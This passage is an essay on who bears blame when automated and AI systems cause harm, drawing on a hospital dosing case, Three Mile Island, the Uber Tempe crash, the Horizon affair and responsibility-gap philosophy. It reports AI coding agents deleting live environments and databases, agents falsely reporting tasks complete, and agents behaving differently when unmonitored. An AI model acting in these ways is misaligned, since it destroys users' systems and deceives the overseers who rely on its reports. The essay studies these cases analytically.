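The last decision in the table is the easiest to miss because it may exist only as a line in a risk assessment. A hospital might accept a system that is wrong once in 200 orders on the grounds that a pharmacist will catch the errors. Suppose ten pharmacists are on duty, every order carries the label, and seven of the pharmacists skip the check. If each of the seven releases 320 orders in a shift, they release 2,240 in total, of which about 11 have a false label that no human will check. The hospital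 is relying on a check that mostly does not happen, and whoever approved the assessment should have asked for evidence that pharmacists were doing it.

### The developer's decisions

| Decision | Test question | Answer in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of error | Did the developer know that the system could use old results, and did it tell the hospital? | Its test records and complaints from other customers should show this |
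| Display of certainty | Can the overseer tell a well-supported output from a doubtful one? | No. The label looks the same however old the result is |
| Hidden information | Does the screen show what the overseer would need in order to doubt the output? | Only if the date of the result appears somewhere on it |
| Marketing | Did the sales material encourage a use that the instructions forbid? | Yes, if it promised savings that depend on skipping the check |

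The marketing question depends partly on where the promised benefit would come from. If the developer advertised that its system saves three minutes an order, but instructed pharmacists in the manual to recalculate every dose, only customers who ignored the manual would save that time. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a milder example of a mixed message. When Tesla released its Autosteer software in 2015, Elon Musk said it was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" and also that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

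The developer has a reasonable defence if it told the hospital about old results and the hospital left the warning out of its training. A supplier can normally expect customers to follow its instructions. That expectation becomes less reasonable once the supplier has evidence that they don't. If the system sends usage data back to the company, and the data show that pharmacists rarely open the kidney result before releasing a labelled order, the developer knew something that it should have acted on. (Whether it must also pay compensation is a legal question with different tests.)

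It also matters whether a better design was available at the time, because it is much harder to blame a developer for an error that nobody knew how to detect. The label could have given the date of the result, or the software could have withheld the label whenever the result was more than a few days old. Neither change would have required a scientific advance.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Even when the deployer's and developer's decisions matter more, the person nearest the accident often takes the blame. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

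One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

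The operators at Three Mile Island faced many alarms at once and had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

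Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the story leaves out people who had more control over the conditions in which the operators worked. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to use a shortcut when testing the valves, to save time and money. The designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they needed to know.

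She traces part of the problem to how regulators define a working machine. Under American certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A hospital could create the same effect with a written rule that the pharmacist is responsible for every dose. A false label would then never count as a system failure, because the pharmacist was supposed to catch it.

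Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of an automation failure that did not produce a crumple zone. This radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Its software indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians gave another. They had no way to tell that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident. She also notes that the system at Three Mile Island, unlike the Therac-25, had performed as designed.

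Misplaced blame is to be expected in these conditions. To show that a particular operator was a moral crumple zone, someone has to establish that the operator had little control over the failure but took most of the blame, and that others with at least as much control escaped it. Elish writes mainly about public perceptions, and experiments on how people divide blame between drivers and automated cars give her some support. But calling blame "misattributed" implies that somebody has worked out where it belongs. An inquiry may therefore conclude that an operator was a moral crumple zone, but the operator can't use the label to avoid an inquiry.

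This matters because some operators had real control and failed to use it. The pharmacist had partial control. They could have checked this order, but not every order at the required pace. The pharmacist would fit Elish's description best if the hospital dismissed them and left the target and the label unchanged.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The hardest test of Elish's idea is a case she discussed before the official investigation was complete. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish recounts that, within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

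The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains strong evidence against the operator. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, but records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

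She told the investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

The evidence against the company is just as detailed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous locations each time the classification changed. It could not predict that she would walk into the car's path, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians cross in such places, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

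The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, it was too late to avoid the collision, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

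Uber had also disabled the car's original collision warning and emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Uber had an alternative to disabling Volvo's system, because after the crash it changed its own radars' frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

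Uber's management of its operators also fails several of the upstream tests. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The division that ran the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

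The NTSB does not assign blame, and its statement of probable cause does not rank the parties by fault. It identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

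The legal consequences were much less evenly spread, and only the operator acquired a criminal record. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation and settled with members of Herzberg's family.

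She was not a moral crumple zone in the full sense, because she had a clear duty, enough time to perform it and no work-related reason to watch television. Her conduct looks like what Reason calls an optimising violation, whereas the pharmacist's short cut helped the hospital meet its own target. Her defenders can fairly say that nobody watches an almost faultless machine attentively for hours, and the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. That would be a good excuse for letting her mind wander, but it is a much weaker one for streaming a programme. It also makes Uber's failure to look at its own recordings harder to defend. Blaming her is justified because she had real control, but that is no reason to blame the company less.

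### The Post Office Horizon affair

In the British Post Office scandal, sub-postmasters took the blame for errors in Horizon, a computer system they had almost no control over. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and at the end of each accounting period they had to declare that their cash and stock matched Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they make up the difference.

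Many of these shortfalls did not exist, but from 2005 the system gave sub-postmasters no way to record a dispute. They had to pay the money or accept the debt before the branch could move on to the next accounting period. Some did neither and signed accounts declaring cash they knew was not there.

Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, and the Post Office did not pursue the theft charge. By 2015 courts across the United Kingdom had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving the Horizon computer system, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office. It maintained throughout that the system was reliable.

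In the *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, the High Court found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had repeatedly caused false discrepancies in branch accounts. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It held that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and failed to disclose them. Prosecutors had treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a proven loss, which in effect left defendants to prove that the money had never gone missing. The court dismissed three other appeals because Horizon's data had not been essential to those prosecutions.

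The developer and the deployer both fail the test of known errors here, and the sub-postmasters fit Elish's description much better than the operator in Tempe does. Their false signatures don't change this. A sub-postmaster who signed knew the accounts were wrong, so the misleading figure doesn't excuse them in the way it would excuse someone who believed it. The better excuse is that every honest option meant paying, or agreeing to owe, money they had not lost.

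An investigator should therefore find out what honest options the release screen gave the pharmacist. If its only button reads "dose checked and released", a pharmacist with no time to check must either make a false statement or stop work. Pressing the button without checking is still wrong, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty than if the screen also had a "released without check" button. A second button would also let the hospital count skipped checks each day.

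### "User error" at Amazon

Companies still describe failures involving AI tools as human error. According to The Standard's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business let the company's own AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system in December 2025. The tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours.

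Amazon disputed this on 20 February, TechTarget reported. In a statement, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was very limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer enquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

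Amazon and the Financial Times could both be right about the main event. The access controls allowed the tool to delete the environment, and the tool chose to do so. A person could have caused the same outage, so AI wasn't necessary for it, but AI could still have played a part. Gizmodo similarly replied that a person could have made the error but an AI agent actually did.

The word "user" also makes Amazon's part harder to see, because Amazon developed the tool, deployed it and employed the engineers who used it. Amazon says in its statement that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This shows that the company could have required peer review earlier, which an individual engineer could not have imposed on everyone else, though adding a safeguard after an accident doesn't prove that leaving it out was negligent.

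The argument resumed after further outages in March. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, that AI had not caused it, and that its own systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the full records. The deletion may have had a good reason, such as a mistake in the draft, but an investigator would want to know who made it and why.

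In Nolan's main example, "user error" seems mostly fair. Alexey Grigorev let an AI coding agent update his website, and a small mistake in setting up a new laptop led the agent to delete a live database containing years of course data. He eventually recovered the data. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish. Grigorev had chosen the tool, the task and how often the agent had to ask permission, so he was the deployer as well as the overseer. An employee is much less to blame if the company made those choices and also set the deadline.

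### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that the trouble begins with the rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. They variously restrict decisions made without any human involvement, insist that staff remain free to override an algorithm, or require their involvement to be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

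1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong.
3. So the oversight does not remove the risks that made it necessary.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe enough to use and gives the agency and the supplier someone else to blame when it fails.

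A rule requiring human review can shift blame to the reviewer even if nobody intends it to. A hospital manager may sincerely think that having a pharmacist check every order protects patients. After an accident, the rule will still protect the hospital and the developer from blame, because it makes the pharmacist the person who should have caught the error.

The second step is the most open to challenge, because experiments on automation bias show large differences between tasks. The pharmacists in Lester's study, who could check quickly, mostly resisted the wrong advice, while the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mostly followed it. Green's premise is therefore too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms, but it is a sound warning against assuming that they can.

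His proposed remedy fits this narrower reading. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency was allowed to go ahead. The hospital's plan would have failed at the first stage, because timing the check would have shown that the oversight didn't work.

### Oversight that gives people knowledge, power and time

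The best answer to Green is to design oversight so that the overseer can do it. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its results, which are fewer and less serious harms, so on their definition a signature alone does not show that oversight was effective. An overseer needs the ability to spot and correct errors, as well as time and resources, which Gaube and colleagues count among the organisational factors that affect whether oversight works.

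They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects individual outputs, as the pharmacist should. In *systemic oversight*, someone looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system or the work redesigned. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. The hospital seems to have relied almost entirely on real-time oversight, although only systemic oversight could have shown that the label was failing for patients whose kidneys had recently got worse.

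A better arrangement need not double the number of pharmacists. Suppose an order takes one minute without the kidney check. Forty orders then take 40 minutes, which leaves time in each hour for six full checks of three minutes. If 1 patient in 100 has recently got worse, as in the earlier example, six checks an hour would be plenty if they went to the right patients.

Software could do part of the selection by comparing dates. If a newer kidney result exists, the system should use it, without relying on a person to notice when it doesn't. The pharmacist's attention is more useful for information the software may lack, such as that a patient whose last result was normal has just arrived severely dehydrated. The pharmacist would also need the power to hold an order without being penalized for missing the target, and someone to call who could switch the label off.

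The hospital could then test whether this works by adding orders with false labels, which a second person would stop before they reached a patient. If pharmacists caught 27 out of 30, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. Though imprecise, this estimate would be far better evidence than a statement in a risk assessment.

This kind of design would also change how much blame an overseer deserves. A pharmacist who ignored one of six specific warnings, with three minutes set aside to deal with it, would have a much weaker excuse than the pharmacist in the original case. If the hospital decides it can't spare those minutes, it should stop counting the check as a protection and decide whether the system is safe enough to use without it.

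## Deciding whether the AI system itself can bear blame

After an accident like the pharmacist's, someone will probably blame the AI. They could mean that the system caused the harm, that it was defective, or that it was at fault in the way a person can be. An investigator can establish causation and a defect without asking whether software can be at fault.

| Claim | What would establish it | In the hospital case |
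|---|---|---|
| The system caused the harm | The harm would not have happened without the system's output | True if the pharmacist would have done the check on an unlabelled order |
| The system was defective | It did not work as specified, or the specification was unsafe | True on at least one of these grounds, because the label vouched for a dose based on an old result |
| The system is blameworthy | It had the control and understanding that make blame fitting | Nothing in the facts suggests it |

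If the developer specified that the system should import kidney results once a night, the software may have worked exactly as specified and still produced a false label. The defect would then be in the specification, which people wrote. Saying "the AI ignored the latest result" would seem to blame the software for their design decision.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI systems can cause harms for which nobody is to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from an older rule for dividing responsibility between a machine's operator and its manufacturer. The operator is responsible as long as the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule assigns responsibility based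 on control, since operators can learn from the manual what the machine will do and then decide how to use it.

Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift whose software adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift properly, but the software has since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the wait. Because this kind of software learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

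Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a war crime that neither could control, and pointless to blame the weapon, because it cannot suffer punishment. Together, the two philosophers' arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
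2. No human had that control and foresight over this output.
3. The system is not a fit subject of blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

A responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is missing where there ought to be some, so this conclusion alone does not establish one. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody sees that as a problem.

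The argument fails in the hospital case because using an old kidney result is an ordinary software fault that a developer can foresee, test for and warn about. It would be more convincing if a neural network had recommended the dose after weighing hundreds of details in the patient's record. Suppose the developer had tested the network thoroughly, but it recommended a badly wrong dose for one patient with a combination of conditions that no reasonable test would have covered. Nobody could have predicted that dose, and perhaps nobody could explain it afterwards.

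### Replies to the argument

The premise that no human had control is the easiest to attack. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with humans, who initiate, supervise and manage the machine's part, rather than independently. A hospital that can monitor a system and switch it off likewise has considerable control over the harm the system does, even if it can't control each output. This reply works well if the hospital never monitored its system, but less well if the hospital did everything it reasonably could and the neural network still produced one disastrous dose.

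Matthias also dismisses statistical foresight too quickly. He says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform can't rule out errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But a hospital that knows one label in 200 is false can foresee that some patient will eventually get the wrong dose, though not which one. That foresight is enough to give it a duty to take precautions. Matthias also allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning. The responsibility gap he describes is therefore limited to cases where people took reasonable precautions against the kinds of error they could foresee.

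In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) goes further and denies that new technologies create a gap at all, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to them. People do adapt their ideas of responsibility, as they have with companies, but an adaptation can be unfair. A hospital could close the gap by declaring pharmacists responsible for every output of the neural network, and they would then be blamed for harm they could not have prevented.

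Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, with different causes and remedies. Matthias was concerned with the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can no longer explain why they and their systems acted as they did. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who should prevent harm don't recognise that duty or don't act on it.

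This is a useful way to look at the hospital, where many people could be blamed but apparently nobody had the job of finding out when the label went wrong. The hospital can close this active responsibility gap by giving someone that job, but not by punishing the pharmacist. If the hospital also can't tell the patient's family why the label appeared, it needs better records, and punishing the pharmacist wouldn't provide those either.

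Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, make someone carry the responsibility for it, or delegate it. Danaher thinks that delegating it to a machine spares people some of the psychological and moral burden. The pharmacist's case wasn't tragic in this sense, because there was a suitable dose and a way to find it in three minutes.

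### When a human was there to check

Matthias considered having a human expert verify the machine's conclusions and take responsibility for them, but he rejected this as impractical. One of his examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He thought that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The hospital kept the expert but allowed less time than the check takes, a compromise Matthias did not foresee. This way it gets most of the savings from automation and still has a professional's name on every order.

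The overseer's presence does not necessarily mean that a human had control, because a person can have the job of checking an output without being able to tell whether it is wrong. Matthias notes that this can happen when the machine uses information the person lacks or works too fast for anyone to follow. If the neural network recommended a dose that no pharmacist could check against anything else, the pharmacist never had the control that would justify blame. Blaming the pharmacist to fill the responsibility gap would be a clear case of the moral crumple zone.

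Companies have a motive to shift blame from the AI system to the human overseer. Kirwan, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, expects that developers will be tempted to say after an accident that "the human remains in charge". He calls this disingenuous if the system was partly in control or heavily influenced the person. He also worries that once a regulator has certified a system as fit for purpose, people will tend to suspect the human when something goes wrong.

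An investigator can guard against this by asking what the overseer could have done to discover this particular error. If the answer is "nothing", the overseer is not to blame, even if nobody else is either. Matthias gives a precedent that involves no learning machine. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. A hospital could similarly compensate the patient harmed by the neural network without blaming anyone.

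The pharmacist in the original case does not have this defence, because opening the kidney result would have revealed the error.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

A patient harmed by the neural network would probably still want an explanation, even if nobody was to blame. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents a theory meant for such cases, on which a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. This answerability is "strict" in the legal sense that it doesn't require fault. It is milder than strict legal liability, however, because a person can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care.

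Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents can rightly ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he would wrong them if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. A short answer may be enough, for example, that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

Kiener explains why the driver owes this by borrowing an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason for doing something does not disappear when one fails to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver whose precautions failed still has a reason to do the next best thing for the family, which Kiener thinks includes answering to them. He claims only that this best explains what the driver should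 do, not that he has proved it. Unlike a witness, who only has to report what happened, the driver also has to justify his own conduct. This is a reply to the sceptic who says that the driver owes the parents sympathy and information, as a decent witness would, without being responsible for anything.

Baum and colleagues apply the theory to people in charge of AI agents. They imagine a research group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. She never sees most of its replies, and over time it declines so many meetings that one student no longer gets any supervision. The student can demand an explanation. The leader might justify what happened by showing that the agent ranked her commitments correctly. She might instead offer the excuse that her instructions should have treated students differently, but that she could not reasonably have known this. Blame is an option only if she can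 do neither.

David Shoemaker would object that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the leader had an earlier opportunity. She could have taken precautions when she wrote the agent's instructions, and again each time she reviewed its work. This stretches the word "opportunity", because a chance to guard against a kind of harm isn't always a chance to prevent a particular instance of it. That is acceptable when she owes only an explanation, but it would be unfair if her employer treated an incomplete explanation as proof of guilt.

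The theory fits the pharmacist less well. The research leader chose her agent and wrote its instructions, but the pharmacist did neither. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's rules may limit what the person in charge can decide, and they leave aside cases in which several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. A hospital involves all these complications.

The theory still works for the pharmacist if the investigator asks only about precautions the pharmacist could have taken. The pharmacist should explain why they released the order without opening the result, and whether they could have held the order or warned a manager about the target. The hospital should explain why each order got 90 seconds, and the developer should explain why the system used an old result. In the neural-network version, the pharmacist contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against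 wrong doses, so Kiener's condition still applies. But if the pharmacist answers that they had no way to tell, the hospital should accept that as a complete answer.

### Too many people who owe an answer

If people can owe an answer without being at fault, a harm involving AI will rarely leave too few people to ask, and Kiener thinks there will usually be too many. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it. He rejects the idea that each person is less responsible when more people share responsibility. Baum and colleagues agree that an AI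 agent's provider and the person in charge of it may both be fully answerable for the same harm.

In the hospital, the pharmacist, the manager who set the target, whoever planned the training and several of the developer's staff might all owe the patient an answer. The technician who filed the old result probably would not, because they had no duty to guard against later overdoses.

Kiener argues that it is impractical to demand an answer from everyone, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. People will probably start with the pharmacist, whose name is on the order. One solution Kiener discusses is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily, which makes it fair to direct questions to that person. The hospital's chief executive could do this by promising the family a single account that covered the target, the training and the software. That account would have to come from someone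 with the power to get answers from every department and from the developer, which the pharmacist lacks.

Kiener also suggests approaching the people with the most responsibility first, but philosophers disagree about how to measure responsibility. Suppose two people's acts were both necessary for a harm and neither was sufficient. On one view, causing a harm means supplying the force behind it, so each person contributed less than someone whose act was enough on its own. On another, it means making a difference to whether the harm happens, so each contributed more than they would have if either act had been enough, because either person could have prevented the harm alone. The label and the skipped check were both necessary for the patient's overdose, so this dispute affects everyone involved in the hospital case.

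Kiener suggests that blame might be unnecessary if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, although he accepts that it can be appropriate when an inquiry finds fault. This seems too optimistic if answering carries no penalty. A company could give a patient's family a full and polite account of a known defect and then keep selling the product.

### What a system would need in order to deserve blame

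Most philosophers accept that an AI system is not a fit subject of blame. Faas and colleagues explain that the dominant theories limit moral agency to beings with the abilities of a typical adult human, which excludes very young children, animals and computers. But an AI system that had those abilities might qualify. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard argues that existing accounts of responsibility could support a workable way of holding AI systems responsible.

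Those who think an AI system can bear blame can point out that people already blame companies, which have no feelings. They can also argue that blame should depend on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Current language models can state a rule, explain why an act would break it and change their output when someone objects. If a system did all this reliably and acted on its own assessment of the reasons, it would be hard to explain why only a human could be at fault for the same act.

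Reliability is still a problem. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models do well on neatly written ethical puzzles but struggle to pick out what matters morally from a mass of irrelevant detail. Hospital records are much more like that mass of detail than like a neat puzzle. To be blameworthy, a system would also have to give its real reasons for acting, but models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced their answers.

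It is also unclear what people would be blaming. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and replace them all overnight. If last month's version harmed the patient, blaming this month's version may be like blaming a new employee for a predecessor's mistake. Sparrow also objects that a system must be able to suffer in order to be punished. No accepted test can determine whether an AI system has experiences, so nobody can yet show that one meets this condition. A fine would not help, because the system owns nothing and its owner would have to pay.

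The hospital can still switch the system off, restrict its use or ask the developer to retrain it. The hospital can justify these measures as repairs or precautions without deciding whether the system deserves them, even though they might look like punishments.

Even if a system did deserve blame, the people around it would not deserve less. Managers who leave an unsuitable employee unsupervised are at fault even when the employee also behaves badly. Treating the system as a moral agent too early could also make oversight worse. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers might then assume its recommendations already account for moral considerations.

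### Whether just-culture terms can apply to a system

Kirwan asks whether "gross negligence", "wilful violations" and "destructive acts" could ever describe an AI system's conduct, since the terms imply intent and an understanding of right and wrong. A system can do something destructive in the ordinary sense, such as deleting a live database. Negligence is harder to apply, because its standard is what a reasonable person would do. An investigator can adapt the substitution test by giving the same order to other systems of the same type. If they all notice the old kidney result, this may show that the hospital bought a poor product, but not that the product was negligent.

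"Wilful violation" is the hardest term to apply to an AI system. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to provoke failures in working AI agents and found that some reported a task as complete when the computer's records showed otherwise. A pharmacist who did this knowingly would be making a false declaration. An agent might do it because it misread the result of its own action, or because its training rewarded reports of success more than actual success.

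These explanations would be easier to tell apart if investigators knew whether the agent had the rule in its instructions, whether its records showed the step as unfinished, and whether it breaks the rule more often when nothing appears to be monitoring it. If the agent broke rules only when nothing appeared to be monitoring it, that would be alarming and a good reason to stop using it, whether or not "wilful" is the right word. The report should therefore describe the behaviour: the agent had the instruction, did not follow it and reported that it had.

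People who fear punishment report fewer mistakes, and something similar can happen with an AI system even if it feels no fear. If a developer penalises an agent in training whenever it reports an error, the agent may learn to report fewer errors without making fewer. This gives developers a reason to reward accurate reports of failure, and hospitals a reason to ask whether developers do so.

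## Dividing the blame and avoiding known biases

If the AI system can't bear blame, the candidates in the hospital case are the pharmacist, the hospital's managers and the developer's staff, and all of them may be at fault. Whoever judges the case can treat blame as a fixed total, so that a bigger share for the hospital leaves a smaller one for the pharmacist. Or they can judge each party separately and accept that several may be fully to blame for the same injury.

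### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The best argument for treating blame as a fixed sum is that compensation has to be divided. If the overdose cost the patient $100,000, the patient can't collect that amount from each of three parties, so somebody has to decide what each finally pays, and percentages are a convenient way to do it. A fixed sum also forces an assessor to compare the parties, whereas merely finding everyone at fault leaves the hospital free to punish whoever is easiest to punish.

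But a fixed sum is a poor description of blame itself. If two lifeguards are both looking at their phones while a swimmer drowns, and either could have saved him, neither is less negligent because the other was too. If blame were a fixed sum, a hospital could require ten pharmacists to sign each order, and each would bear only a tenth of the blame if none of them checked it.

Causal shares don't add up to 100% either. The false label and the skipped check were both necessary for the overdose, so each accounts for 100% of the preventable harm, for a total of 200%.

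Some of the disagreement comes from the word "fully". It can mean that a person has no excuse, or that nobody else is at fault. More than one person can be fully to blame only in the first sense.

A hospital target that left no time for the check gives the pharmacist a good excuse, but the excuse comes from the lack of time, not from the manager's guilt. The pharmacist would have the same excuse if a snowstorm had kept half the pharmacists at home and left the same 90 seconds for each order. A fact should lower the pharmacist's blame only if it would do so even when nobody else was at fault. For example, if the developer ignored complaints from other hospitals, that makes the developer's conduct worse, but it doesn't change what the pharmacist knew or could do.

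Whether to divide blame into percentages depends on what the assessment is for. The hospital and the developer need percentages, or something like them, to settle how much of the compensation each will pay. A disciplinary panel doesn't, because whether the pharmacist was reckless doesn't depend on how careless the developer was. Moral judgement doesn't need them either, for the same reason.

An assessor who needs both kinds of answer can score each party separately, then convert the scores into shares. Suppose the pharmacist gets 40 out of 100 for blame, the hospital 70 and the developer 60. Dividing each score by the total of 170 gives shares of 24%, 41% and 35%. The disciplinary panel should still use the 40, because the 24% would fall if another careless company turned out to be involved, even though the pharmacist's conduct would be the same.

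Percentages also look more exact than they are. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. The participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When these answers made one party look worse than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. The percentages were therefore a fairly good guide to which party people thought was more at fault, but a poor guide to the size of the difference.

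### Where the machine's share goes

Some people will give the AI system a share of the blame anyway. Suppose an assessor gives the overseer 30%, the deployer 40% and the AI system 30%, and then learns that the system can't bear any blame. The assessor then has to decide what to do with the system's 30%.

| What the assessor does with the AI system's 30% | Overseer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Rescales the other shares in proportion | 43% | 57% |
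| Gives it all to the deployer | 30% | 70% |
| Splits it equally | 45% | 55% |

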